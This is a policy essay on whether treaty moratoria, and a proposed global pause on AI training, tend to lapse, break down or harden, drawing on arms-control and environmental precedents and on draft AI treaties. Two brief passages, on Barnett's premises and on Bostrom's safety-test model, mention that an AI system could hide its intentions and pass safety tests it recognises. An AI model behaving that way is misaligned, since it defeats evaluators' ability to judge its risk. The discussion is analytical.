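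A single government can use the same tactic when renewal must be unanimous. The European Union's main sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all its members renew them. In March 2025 Hungary agreed to a renewal only after the others had removed several people from the sanctions list. That December, the other governments responded to this leverage by hardening the rule for the largest item, the frozen reserves of Russia's central bank. They used an emergency power that required only a qualified majority, and kept the reserves frozen without six-monthly votes.

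A sunset clause thus makes a treaty easier to agree at first, because sceptics know that it will end, but later gives those sceptics bargaining power. They have the most power when extending the treaty requires unanimity, because any member can then block the extension.

### An upper limit on the rate of lifting

By the end of 2026, three long-lived restraints will have stood for a combined total of about 131 years: the whaling moratorium for about 40 (since 1986), the Antarctic mining ban for 28 (since 1998) and the partial test ban for 63 (since 1963). Governments have not formally lifted any of them, though they could have.

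If each ban has the same chance, *p*, of being lifted in any year, the chance of 131 years without a lifting is (1 − *p*)¹³¹. By a common convention, statisticians reject values of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value not rejected is about 2.3% a year. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of years observed, gives the same answer. Even at that rate, about 31% of such bans would last fifty years (0.977⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31), and more would last that long at any lower rate.

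The arithmetic in the estimate above is correct, but the sample is biased toward bans that lasted. If governments adopted forty bans in the same year and lifted 5% of those remaining every year, about five would be left after forty years. Someone who picked three of those five because they were well known would count 120 years without a lifting and calculate an upper limit of 2.5% a year, half the true rate. The calculation would leave out the 35 bans that had ended. The three bans in the estimate above were chosen in much the same way.

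Adding one short-lived case, the recombinant DNA halt, changes the result a good deal. The sample then has one lifting in just under 132 years. The upper limit rises to about 3.6% a year, and the share surviving fifty years at that limit falls to about 16%.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. If bans resemble organisations, their risk of ending is highest when they are young, and these three are between 28 and 63 years old. The Antarctic years are also weak evidence about the future, because the rules for lifting that ban change in 2048. Finally, the estimate covers only formal lifting, but a ban can remain in force while the states that most want to break it leave, as happened recently with the convention against anti-personnel mines.

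### Five exits in eight weeks

The 1997 landmine convention prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. No member left in the first 25 years. By then, members had a combined total of more than 3,500 years of membership, so the rule of three would have put the risk of exit below 0.1% per member per year, or at most one exit every six years among about 165 members. Five exits later took effect within eight weeks.

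| Country | Treaty | Joined | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions convention | 2011 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmine convention | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmine convention | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmine convention | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmine convention | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmine convention | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

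The rule failed because it treats each member's decision as independent, and these members were responding to the same threat. Russia never joined the convention, and it has used mines on a large scale since invading Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced its own plan two weeks later. Its parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

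Lithuania had already been the first state to leave the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It had never owned any, but its government argued that it could not rule out a weapon that Russia was using. Critics warned that the decision would encourage exits from other treaties. The landmine withdrawals followed within a year, but that does not prove the critics right, because the invasion gave all five governments a reason to leave whether or not Lithuania had gone first. The joint announcement does suggest that each found it easier to leave alongside others.

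The landmine convention allows no reservations, so a government that wanted mines only for its eastern border had to leave entirely. It could not opt out of one rule, as Norway and Iceland did with whaling. Ukraine could not leave while it was at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention. Several members objected that the text does not allow suspension.

The five departures removed only about 3% of the membership and did not change the legal duties of the states that stayed. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during 2025. Norway is now the only NATO member with a land border with Russia that remains in the convention, and its government criticised Finland's decision to leave. Membership figures understate the loss because the states that left are among those most likely to need mines, and many of the remaining members had little use for the mines they gave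 up.

The exits also created a practical problem within NATO. The convention bars its members from helping anyone do what it prohibits. Britain, Canada and Germany, all members, lead allied forces in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Their soldiers might now serve beside an army that lays mines, but they are not allowed to help lay them.

The convention had a lasting effect even on countries that left. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, and Poland had also eliminated its stockpile, so both would have to buy or make new ones. Polish officials announced plans to resume production. A treaty that requires members to dismantle what they have leaves less overhang when it fails than the 1958 nuclear test halt did.

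### New START reaches its end date

New START expired under its own terms. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and entered into force in February 2011 for ten years. The two governments could extend it once, for up to five years, and did so in 2021, days before it was due to expire. When the extension ran out on 5 February 2026, the treaty had no provision for another, and the governments had not negotiated a replacement.

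Most of the treaty's monitoring had stopped long before it expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits on numbers, which remained in place until the treaty expired. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data.

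In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not formally agree to it before the treaty expired. Trump also wanted any future limits to include China, which had long refused to take part because its arsenal was much smaller.

Because the treaty had only two parties, its expiry left neither bound. Each government lost the right to up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, along with regular exchanges of data about missiles, bombers and their locations. Each can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile. Mutual restraint could continue, as it did for a time after Eisenhower's pledge to halt nuclear tests lapsed in 1959, but each side would again have to guess at part of what the other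 was doing.

Without an end date, New START would have stayed in force after February 2026 by default, but either government could still have withdrawn on three months' notice. An earlier treaty between the two countries, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, had no end date. The United States withdrew from it in August 2019 after accusing Russia of building a prohibited missile, which Russia denied.

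## Whether a global limit on AI would harden into a permanent ban

Some of the restraints described so far ended within months, and others have lasted for decades. People who disagree about pausing AI cite both kinds. A typical proposal would stop companies from using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, but would let people keep using existing models. Supporters want time to learn how to control systems more capable than humans. Some critics doubt that governments would ever end such a pause.

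### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett set out the worry that a limit on AI could become permanent in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without them. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such a pause between 10% and 50%.

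That range includes pauses that eventually end, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent ban. A pause that delayed AI by twelve years would count, provided nobody could have predicted when it would end. Barnett also considered a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, but did not find it particularly plausible.

His argument has four premises:

1. Moratoria on technologies either end quickly or become indefinite bans.
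2. Governments would extend an AI pause by default, because nobody could strictly prove that a new system was safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so proof could take decades or longer.
3. Other groups would adopt the ban for their own ends, for example because they feared losing their jobs or simply preferred the status quo.
4. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so ending it could produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments that foresaw this overhang would hesitate to end the pause.

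Barnett's example of a temporary measure that grew is German nuclear power, but it is weak evidence that a short halt creates a long one, because the moratorium returned the country to an earlier policy. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had postponed the closures only a few months before the Fukushima accident in 2011. After the accident, it shut its oldest reactors for three months, and the shutdown became part of a plan to close all its reactors.

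### Bostrom's version

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The last is hardening, in which a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban" or governments keep extending it without ever making it permanent. Several others involve a pause that is too weak, such as one in which developers move to less careful countries, signatories cheat, or armed forces continue the work under a national security exemption.

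Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could keep being extended. First, people often dread something unpleasant far more when it is imminent than when it is further off, so officials might postpone the launch of advanced AI each time the date arrived, much as a swimmer who has decided to go in balks at the cold water. Second, even if officials weigh the present and future consistently, a pause could continue if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each generation of them can reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and the next then makes the same choice.

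He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A leading developer can pause only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it results from a political campaign that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because strict enforcement would leave no country where development could continue.

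The historical cases fit this ranking fairly well. The biologists who called the recombinant DNA halt could end it themselves, while ending the whaling and Antarctic bans takes the votes of many governments. The text of the whaling moratorium has survived partly because Norway and Iceland can lawfully hunt outside it, not because of strict enforcement. An AI treaty with similar opt-outs might last just as long on paper while its most important members carried on with the work it prohibited.

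### Restraints that fit neither type

Barnett's first premise leaves out breakdown, and one of his own examples shows why that matters.

| Restraint | Barnett's type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Quickly lifted | Lifted after seven months, but binding rules followed |
| US funding for risky virus research, 2014 | Quickly lifted | Lifted after three years; a new suspension began in 2025 |
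| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Became indefinite | Broke down in 1961; a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Became indefinite | Indefinite in many countries; still temporary in Israel after five renewals |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Not among his examples | Still standing, without the votes to repeal it |
| Antarctic mining, 1977 | Not among his examples | Hardened after governments abandoned the planned mining rules |

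The 1958 nuclear moratorium covered all tests, and it collapsed two years before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Barnett wrongly describes it as a moratorium on above-ground tests that governments later turned into law. If an AI pause followed the same course, it would end in a burst of development, and governments would later agree to limit only what they could verify.

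The whaling moratorium supports Barnett's argument better than any example he chose. Governments adopted it with a promised review, and it is still in force four decades later. But nobody had to extend it, because its review clause let it continue by default. Whether an AI pause would last in the same way depends on what happens to it by default, and Barnett's two types do not separate measures that continue by default from those that lapse.

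An indefinite treaty need not be permanent either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, gives the example of the 1947 trade agreement GATT, which governments replaced in 1994 with the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. The new agreement incorporated GATT's rules. Governments might likewise replace a pause on AI with a licensing system that kept many of the restrictions, just as NIH's guidelines kept many of the restrictions on recombinant DNA research when they replaced the moratorium.

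### Does ending a pause require proof of safety?

Barnett's second premise is that the pause would continue unless a strict standard of proof was met. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 set no such condition, and they resumed under graded safeguards while most of the hazards were still unknown. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, stayed in place. Once members of the International Whaling Commission had a cautious method for setting catch limits, they also demanded an inspection scheme, and they never agreed on one.

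Some demands for an AI ban look more like the second case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the statement also required "strong public buy-in". Safety research could in time satisfy the first condition but could not satisfy the second on its own, so a treaty with the same wording could outlast the danger that justified it.

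Regulators also have reason to be cautious. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful, but they get little credit for approving something useful and are seldom blamed for blocking it. Opponents of geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, cite the lack of evidence that it is safe but also oppose the experiments that could supply that evidence.

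An AI pause could run into the same difficulty. Researchers could still study existing models, but Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once they can examine the advanced system itself. If he is right, researchers would gather useful evidence slowly during a pause that began long before anyone could build such a system, and governments would have little reason to change their minds.

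Governments could still act on evidence that falls short of proof. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 80%, the system would pass five tests in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. At 20% it would pass all five about a third of the time, and at 10% about 59% of the time. Such tests could expose a very dangerous system but could not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A government would never end its pause if it insisted on certainty, but it might eventually do so if it accepted some risk. However, no existing test tracks risk this closely, and a system that recognised the test and hid its intentions would pass anyway.

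### When a long pause would be justified

A long pause is a mistake only if the danger has passed or waiting has become too harmful. Bostrom's simplest model measures this trade-off in expected years of life for people alive today. In the model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and could expect about 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone. Waiting lets researchers reduce that risk, but in the meantime people keep dying of other causes.

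The best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the fraction inside the logarithm is one or less, waiting does not help. The formula gives very different answers for different starting points.

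| Initial risk | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None |
| 95% | 1% | About 31 years |

A nine-year pause would look like a dangerous delay to someone who started from a 20% risk, and about right to someone who started from 50%. Two governments with different estimates could therefore accuse each other of bad faith over the same end date. In the third row, where research reduces the risk very slowly, the best choice under the model is not to wait at all, even with a 50% chance of extinction, because waiting would lose more lives than it saves.

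That result depends on leaving future generations out of the calculation, which Bostrom does deliberately in this paper. In earlier work, he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk to everyone who might ever live. Many people would also refuse to risk other people's lives for the prospect of much longer ones. The model is most useful for showing that we can't judge whether a pause has hardened from its length alone, because we also need to know how much danger remains.

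### New supporters and new opponents

Barnett's third premise has good historical support. Governments adopted the whaling moratorium because stocks were depleted and catch limits had failed, and many now defend it because they object to killing whales. An AI pause would attract support from workers who fear for their jobs, artists who resent the use of their work as training data, and people who dislike the technology companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects that some actors might spend resources to keep limits in place after safe AI became possible.

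A norm can outlive the reasons people gave for it, even without an organised lobby. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that if people are publicly shamed for not defending a norm, many will defend it whether or not they agree with it. Their support then adds to the pressure on others. A few sincere believers could sustain such a norm for a long time, and votes and opinion polls would overstate its support.

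But a ban that gains new supporters has not always hardened. If voters come to oppose advanced AI because it would put them out of work, and their governments would adopt the ban again for that reason, the ban has current public consent. Barnett would still consider it a serious mistake, but he would be objecting to the public's judgement of AI, and a better procedure for ending the pause would not resolve that objection.

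The premise also largely leaves out the groups that would want the pause to end. Research cloning had a lobby, and California and Australia allowed it. AI companies would have far more money than the supporters of research cloning did. Under a limit on new models, they would still earn income from existing ones, so they could afford to campaign for years. Military planners who expected an advantage from better AI would probably join them.

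Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the 2023 debate, reports a reply to Barnett from David Manheim, who supports a moratorium. Manheim mostly accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant. Such agreement may not come, though. Members of the International Whaling Commission have never agreed that its moratorium is irrelevant, and under a three-quarters rule, a committed quarter of them can keep a restriction that everyone else thinks is pointless.

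### The search for overhang in other technologies

Barnett's fourth premise depends partly on whether a jump would follow a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 technologies, most with cost and production figures, and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. It looked for cases where an outside event, such as a law or a war, interrupted a steady trend, and rapid growth back towards the old trend followed because an essential input had improved in the meantime.

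The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers kept improving aircraft engines and developed the jet, but private buyers had little access to jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, which then rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend. Few people were spending money on such cars, so a lack of interest may have caused the delay as much as the war did.

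Optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then improved quickly, but the causes were technical, since engineers had exhausted one design and needed another. The researcher also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while producers elsewhere kept improving their methods. There are no comparable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

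These results count against treating overhang as the normal consequence of a pause, but they are limited by a shortage of suitable cases, because governments seldom ban a technology and then remove every restriction. AI Impacts offers this as one reason for the result, arguing that the coalition behind a temporary ban usually survives to defend it while the industry grows weaker. If that is right, the search lends some support to Barnett's second premise, even though it weakens his fourth.

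AI Impacts also suggests that investors and skilled workers would leave a banned field, and that chipmakers would improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. These effects would depend on the kind of pause. A ban on nearly all AI would badly hurt chip sales, but if the limit covered only training more powerful models, many people would still need chips to run existing ones, so chips would probably keep getting better.

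When the 1958 halt on nuclear testing broke down, the burst of tests that followed was a clearer jump than anything in those graphs. Untested bomb designs had built up during the halt, and AI researchers could accumulate untested ideas in the same way. Governments could reduce the danger of a jump by raising a limit in small steps instead of removing it at once. This would also make them less afraid to start lifting it. Fear of a jump could otherwise prolong a pause even if no jump would have followed.

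### Too durable, or impossible to enforce?

Barnett claims that governments would probably keep extending a pause, but also that they could not sustain one for more than a few decades without a world government, and probably a global police state, because training advanced AI would eventually become cheap. If the second claim is true and governments refuse to build a police state, the pause would break down within a few decades rather than become permanent.

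His figures show how quickly enforcement might become harder. He assumed that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and cited an estimate from computer vision that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. A dangerous model that cost $1 billion to train when the pause began would cost $1 million after about 25 years if the price of computing alone fell, halving every two and a half years. If methods also kept improving at the computer-vision rate, its cost would fall that far in less than six years.

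The two claims can both be true if they apply to different periods. In the early years, only a few companies could afford the forbidden training runs, and governments could find them by tracking advanced chips. Political inertia might then be enough to keep the pause going for a decade or more, long enough to meet Barnett's definition. Later, governments would have to watch many more people or let the limit fail. On this reading, the pause is much more likely to last too long and then collapse than to last forever.

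How long the early period lasts depends on whether the pause slows research as well as training. Banning large training runs would remove much of the reason to study better methods, and some researchers would change careers. Others could still improve methods using small models, though, and inspectors cannot easily tell such work from ordinary software development.

Alexander considers the fear of world dictatorship misplaced. He argues that global treaties usually fail because governments do not sign them or because they do not work, and that voters who dislike AI would still object once a ban affected their laptops. He also observes that local planning rules have almost stopped California from building houses, which nobody a century ago would have believed possible without a police state. That comparison shows how much ordinary regulation can block, but a computer program is much easier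 to copy and hide than a house.

Grace argues more broadly that people can hold back without central control. Scientists in many countries have avoided genetically modifying human embryos for reproduction, for instance, although no global treaty requires it, and one who defied the norm went to prison. Norms like this can work when few people are tempted and the damage from one violation is small. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by nearly all developers would not be enough.

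### A more valuable technology than any before it

AI's commercial value is the strongest reason to expect a pause on it to end early. The restraints that lasted longest mostly covered things that governments or companies could give up without losing much. Nobody had found a profitable way to mine Antarctica, few people were buying whale meat, and cloning had almost no customers.

Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly suppose. She lists technologies that she thinks had substantial economic value but that people slowed down over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and many kinds of medical research. From the 1970s until the 2000s, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

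The value of a technology to society differs from what any one company or state can earn from it. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting climate change, and cost perhaps a thousandth as much, but no company could collect most of those benefits. The group regards this uncertainty about who would profit as the biggest weakness in its case studies. It expects developers to capture a larger share of the value from AI than anyone could from nuclear power or geoengineering, so the pressure to resume AI development would probably be stronger than these examples suggest.

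Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on abandoned technologies reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them, which suggests that even strategically important technologies are not inevitable. But he finds that restraint came more easily when a project needed many years of work before it produced any return, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI does not meet the first two conditions, because it earns money at every stage and has several competing developers. Public dislike has become more plausible since he wrote in 2022. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

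AI also differs in a way that favours restraint. In the cases collected by AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, someone passed up a likely profit because of harm to others, whereas uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its makers too. Roussel and colleagues model this shared risk as a game in which two rival states each choose whether to pause or race, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. If both governments believe that a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, a mutual pause is in both their interests. When the two are closely matched and fear each other more than they fear losing control, both race.

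A simpler calculation than theirs shows that rivals have less reason to keep such a pause as AI becomes safer. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. If two equal rivals both pause until AI is safe, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone has a 15% risk of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the loss from a catastrophe. Pausing is better only if *C* is greater than about 2.3. If safety research then cuts the risk to 1%, racing is worth 0.99 − 0.01*C*, and pausing is better only if *C* is greater than 49.

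Progress on safety therefore makes a pause between rivals harder to maintain, the opposite of what Barnett predicts. The calculation leaves out domestic politics, the source of most of his concerns, and assumes that a state could race without its rival noticing and responding. The result is also unwelcome for supporters of a pause, because a government may abandon its restraint when it believes the risk has become small, even if that belief is wrong.

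### Voluntary restraint by AI companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. A few months later, the organisers of the debate Barnett took part in could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Alexander called the letter a compromise signed by people who supported stronger or more specific plans. One objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway.

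Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a more specific commitment in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

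Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

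Later that year OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In mid-November OpenAI released a newer model, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Withholding one model while developing others is closer to a safety standard than to a moratorium. Like the graded rules agreed at Asilomar, this approach gave developers a way to continue.

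These episodes show little tendency to harden. Company restraint has been short, conditional or easy to withdraw, and Anthropic's executive cited competition as the reason. Competition would also put pressure on governments, as it did when the Soviet Union ended its unilateral halt to nuclear tests in 1987.

But a broken promise that bound only one company is weak evidence against a treaty that would also bind its competitors. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge would be much less persuasive if every major developer had to stop and each could check on the others. The episodes are even weaker evidence about whether governments could end a treaty once the danger had passed. Anthropic could change its policy on its own, but a government that wanted to lift a treaty limit would need other governments to agree, and some might prefer to keep it.

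## How an AI agreement could set the conditions for its own end

Governments that agree to limit AI could also agree at the start on how the limit would end. Finke observes in a July 2026 paper that earlier proposals concentrated on the restrictions and largely neglected how to end them. Some people see the lack of an agreed ending as an obstacle to any agreement.

### A five-year limit with conditions to follow

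Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. They could later raise the cap in steps or end it. No signatory could switch off another's chips, so a great power that broke the agreement would lose little except its reputation.

Finke looked for models in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. Some had expiry dates, and most set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. None contained a condition for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have little to copy.

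Finke thinks a good condition for relaxing the cap would have four properties. Most importantly, it should accurately track the real danger, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and other groups may try to keep the cap in place. Second in importance, it should respect sovereignty, because a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. Governments should also be able to tell whether the condition has been met, and it helps if earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

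Finke grades seven options against these properties, and none does well on all of them. Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, rates high for accuracy. However, it has little precedent and is harder to verify than a date. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on the actual level of danger. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. If the cap lasted until governments had created a single global AI project, any government whose membership was required could keep it in force by staying out.

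The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so signatories could react if an outsider started building one.

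The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem and agreed on binding limits two years later in Montreal. Finke would reverse the order, applying the limits from the first day and leaving only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

The plan's weak point is what happens if governments accept neither the conditions nor an extension. Finke does not say, but an agreement written to last five years would presumably lapse. A government that wanted it to end would then only have to reject whatever the organisation proposed. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of signatories could be enough, which would stop a small state from blocking a proposal but would not stop the United States or China.

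When the planned rules for Antarctic mining failed, the restraint hardened into a ban, partly because no company was ready to mine. AI companies, by contrast, would be ready to train larger models on the day the cap ended.

### Five ways to end a limit

| Ending rule | Who decides | Default outcome | How people could manipulate it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The drafters, in advance; later, whoever votes on renewal | The limit ends | Developers prepare for the day after; lobbying peaks before the deadline | Early lifting |
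| Technical test | Whoever sets and runs the test | The limit stays until a system passes | Developers build systems to pass the test; opponents demand a harder one | Early lifting if the test is easy, ossification if it is impossible |
| Vote | The member governments | The limit stays | Each side recruits members or trades favours for votes | Ossification, especially with a high threshold |
| Expert finding | A council or agency | The limit stays until the experts act | Governments and companies influence appointments | Either, depending on who appoints the experts |
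| Public consent | Voters, or whoever measures opinion | The limit stays | Campaigns and the wording of questions | Ossification, if fear outlasts the danger |

A fixed date is the only one of these rules that ends the limit without anyone having to act. Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to expire would spend its last years preparing for a burst of activity. Governments might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

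If a treaty limits AI until a technical test is passed, how long the limit lasts depends on how hard the test is. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system meets safety requirements, but Finke notes that many developers treat this as intractable. If they are right, a treaty that demanded such a proof would in effect be a permanent ban. A practical test, by contrast, can be too easy to pass. In one trial that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on every test question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, governments would have relaxed the limit too soon.

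A vote lets governments weigh things that no test measures, such as unemployment or the medical benefits of better AI. But if lifting a restriction requires a large majority, a minority can keep it in place when most countries no longer want it. Giving every country an equal vote would also give most of the votes to states that have no advanced AI industry. They would bear much of the risk but get few of the profits, which might make them more cautious than the states doing the research.

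Experts can respond to new evidence faster than a conference of governments. Finke doubts that governments would accept a council's estimate of the overall risk, because they may worry about different dangers or tolerate more risk than the council does. Narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of agreed problems, would leave less room for such disputes, but whoever wrote the list would have to judge whether solving those problems is enough.

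An expert finding could also start a halt instead of ending one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Development would continue by default, so disagreement or delay among the experts would favour developers. A halt would therefore be unlikely to ossify, but it might come too late.

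Public consent is the vaguest of the five. The October 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, public consent and scientific consensus on safety. Both are minimum conditions, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift it. The statement also does not specify who would judge whether they had been met. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that only 5% favoured the status quo in the polling published with the statement.

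That poll measured support for a prohibition, and a later one could do the same for ending it. But a treaty would have to define "strong" and decide which countries' publics count. A government that does not allow free polling or elections could report whatever level of consent suited it.

### Draft treaties and bills

Most existing proposals favour keeping an agreement in force. The earliest of these, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train. The treaty would have no expiry date, but governments would review the limit at least once a year, and a state could withdraw on six months' notice.

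Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence. But the treaty would only commit governments to negotiate about creating this agency, and if those talks failed, nobody would have the power to decide that this condition had been met. The agency would also do research on controlling powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work.

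The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has published two versions of a proposed treaty. In the earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, any party could block an amendment to the main text, but a majority of a 15-member council could change the limits on computing power. Governments could therefore relax the restrictions considerably without amending the treaty.

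MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives these powers to fewer governments. Under Article XIV, an Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus. It would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but it could not change anything. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body could adjust the computing limits, subject to a veto by council members.

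Article XV would keep the agreement in force indefinitely. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. Afterwards the other parties could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence. Because withdrawing would not free a state from the prohibition, it would have little reason to withdraw lawfully, and a government determined to build advanced AI might prefer to break the rules in secret.

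In the United States, a September 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence with no end date. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would continue if Congress was slow to fund the regulator or the regulator was slow to write the rules, just as the American suspension of risky virus research continued when officials missed their deadline.

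Once the rules were in place, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Licensing would then replace the pause, much as graded rules replaced the halt on recombinant DNA research. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal the ban, which its sponsors call permanent. Repeal would not release the United States from any such treaty it had joined.

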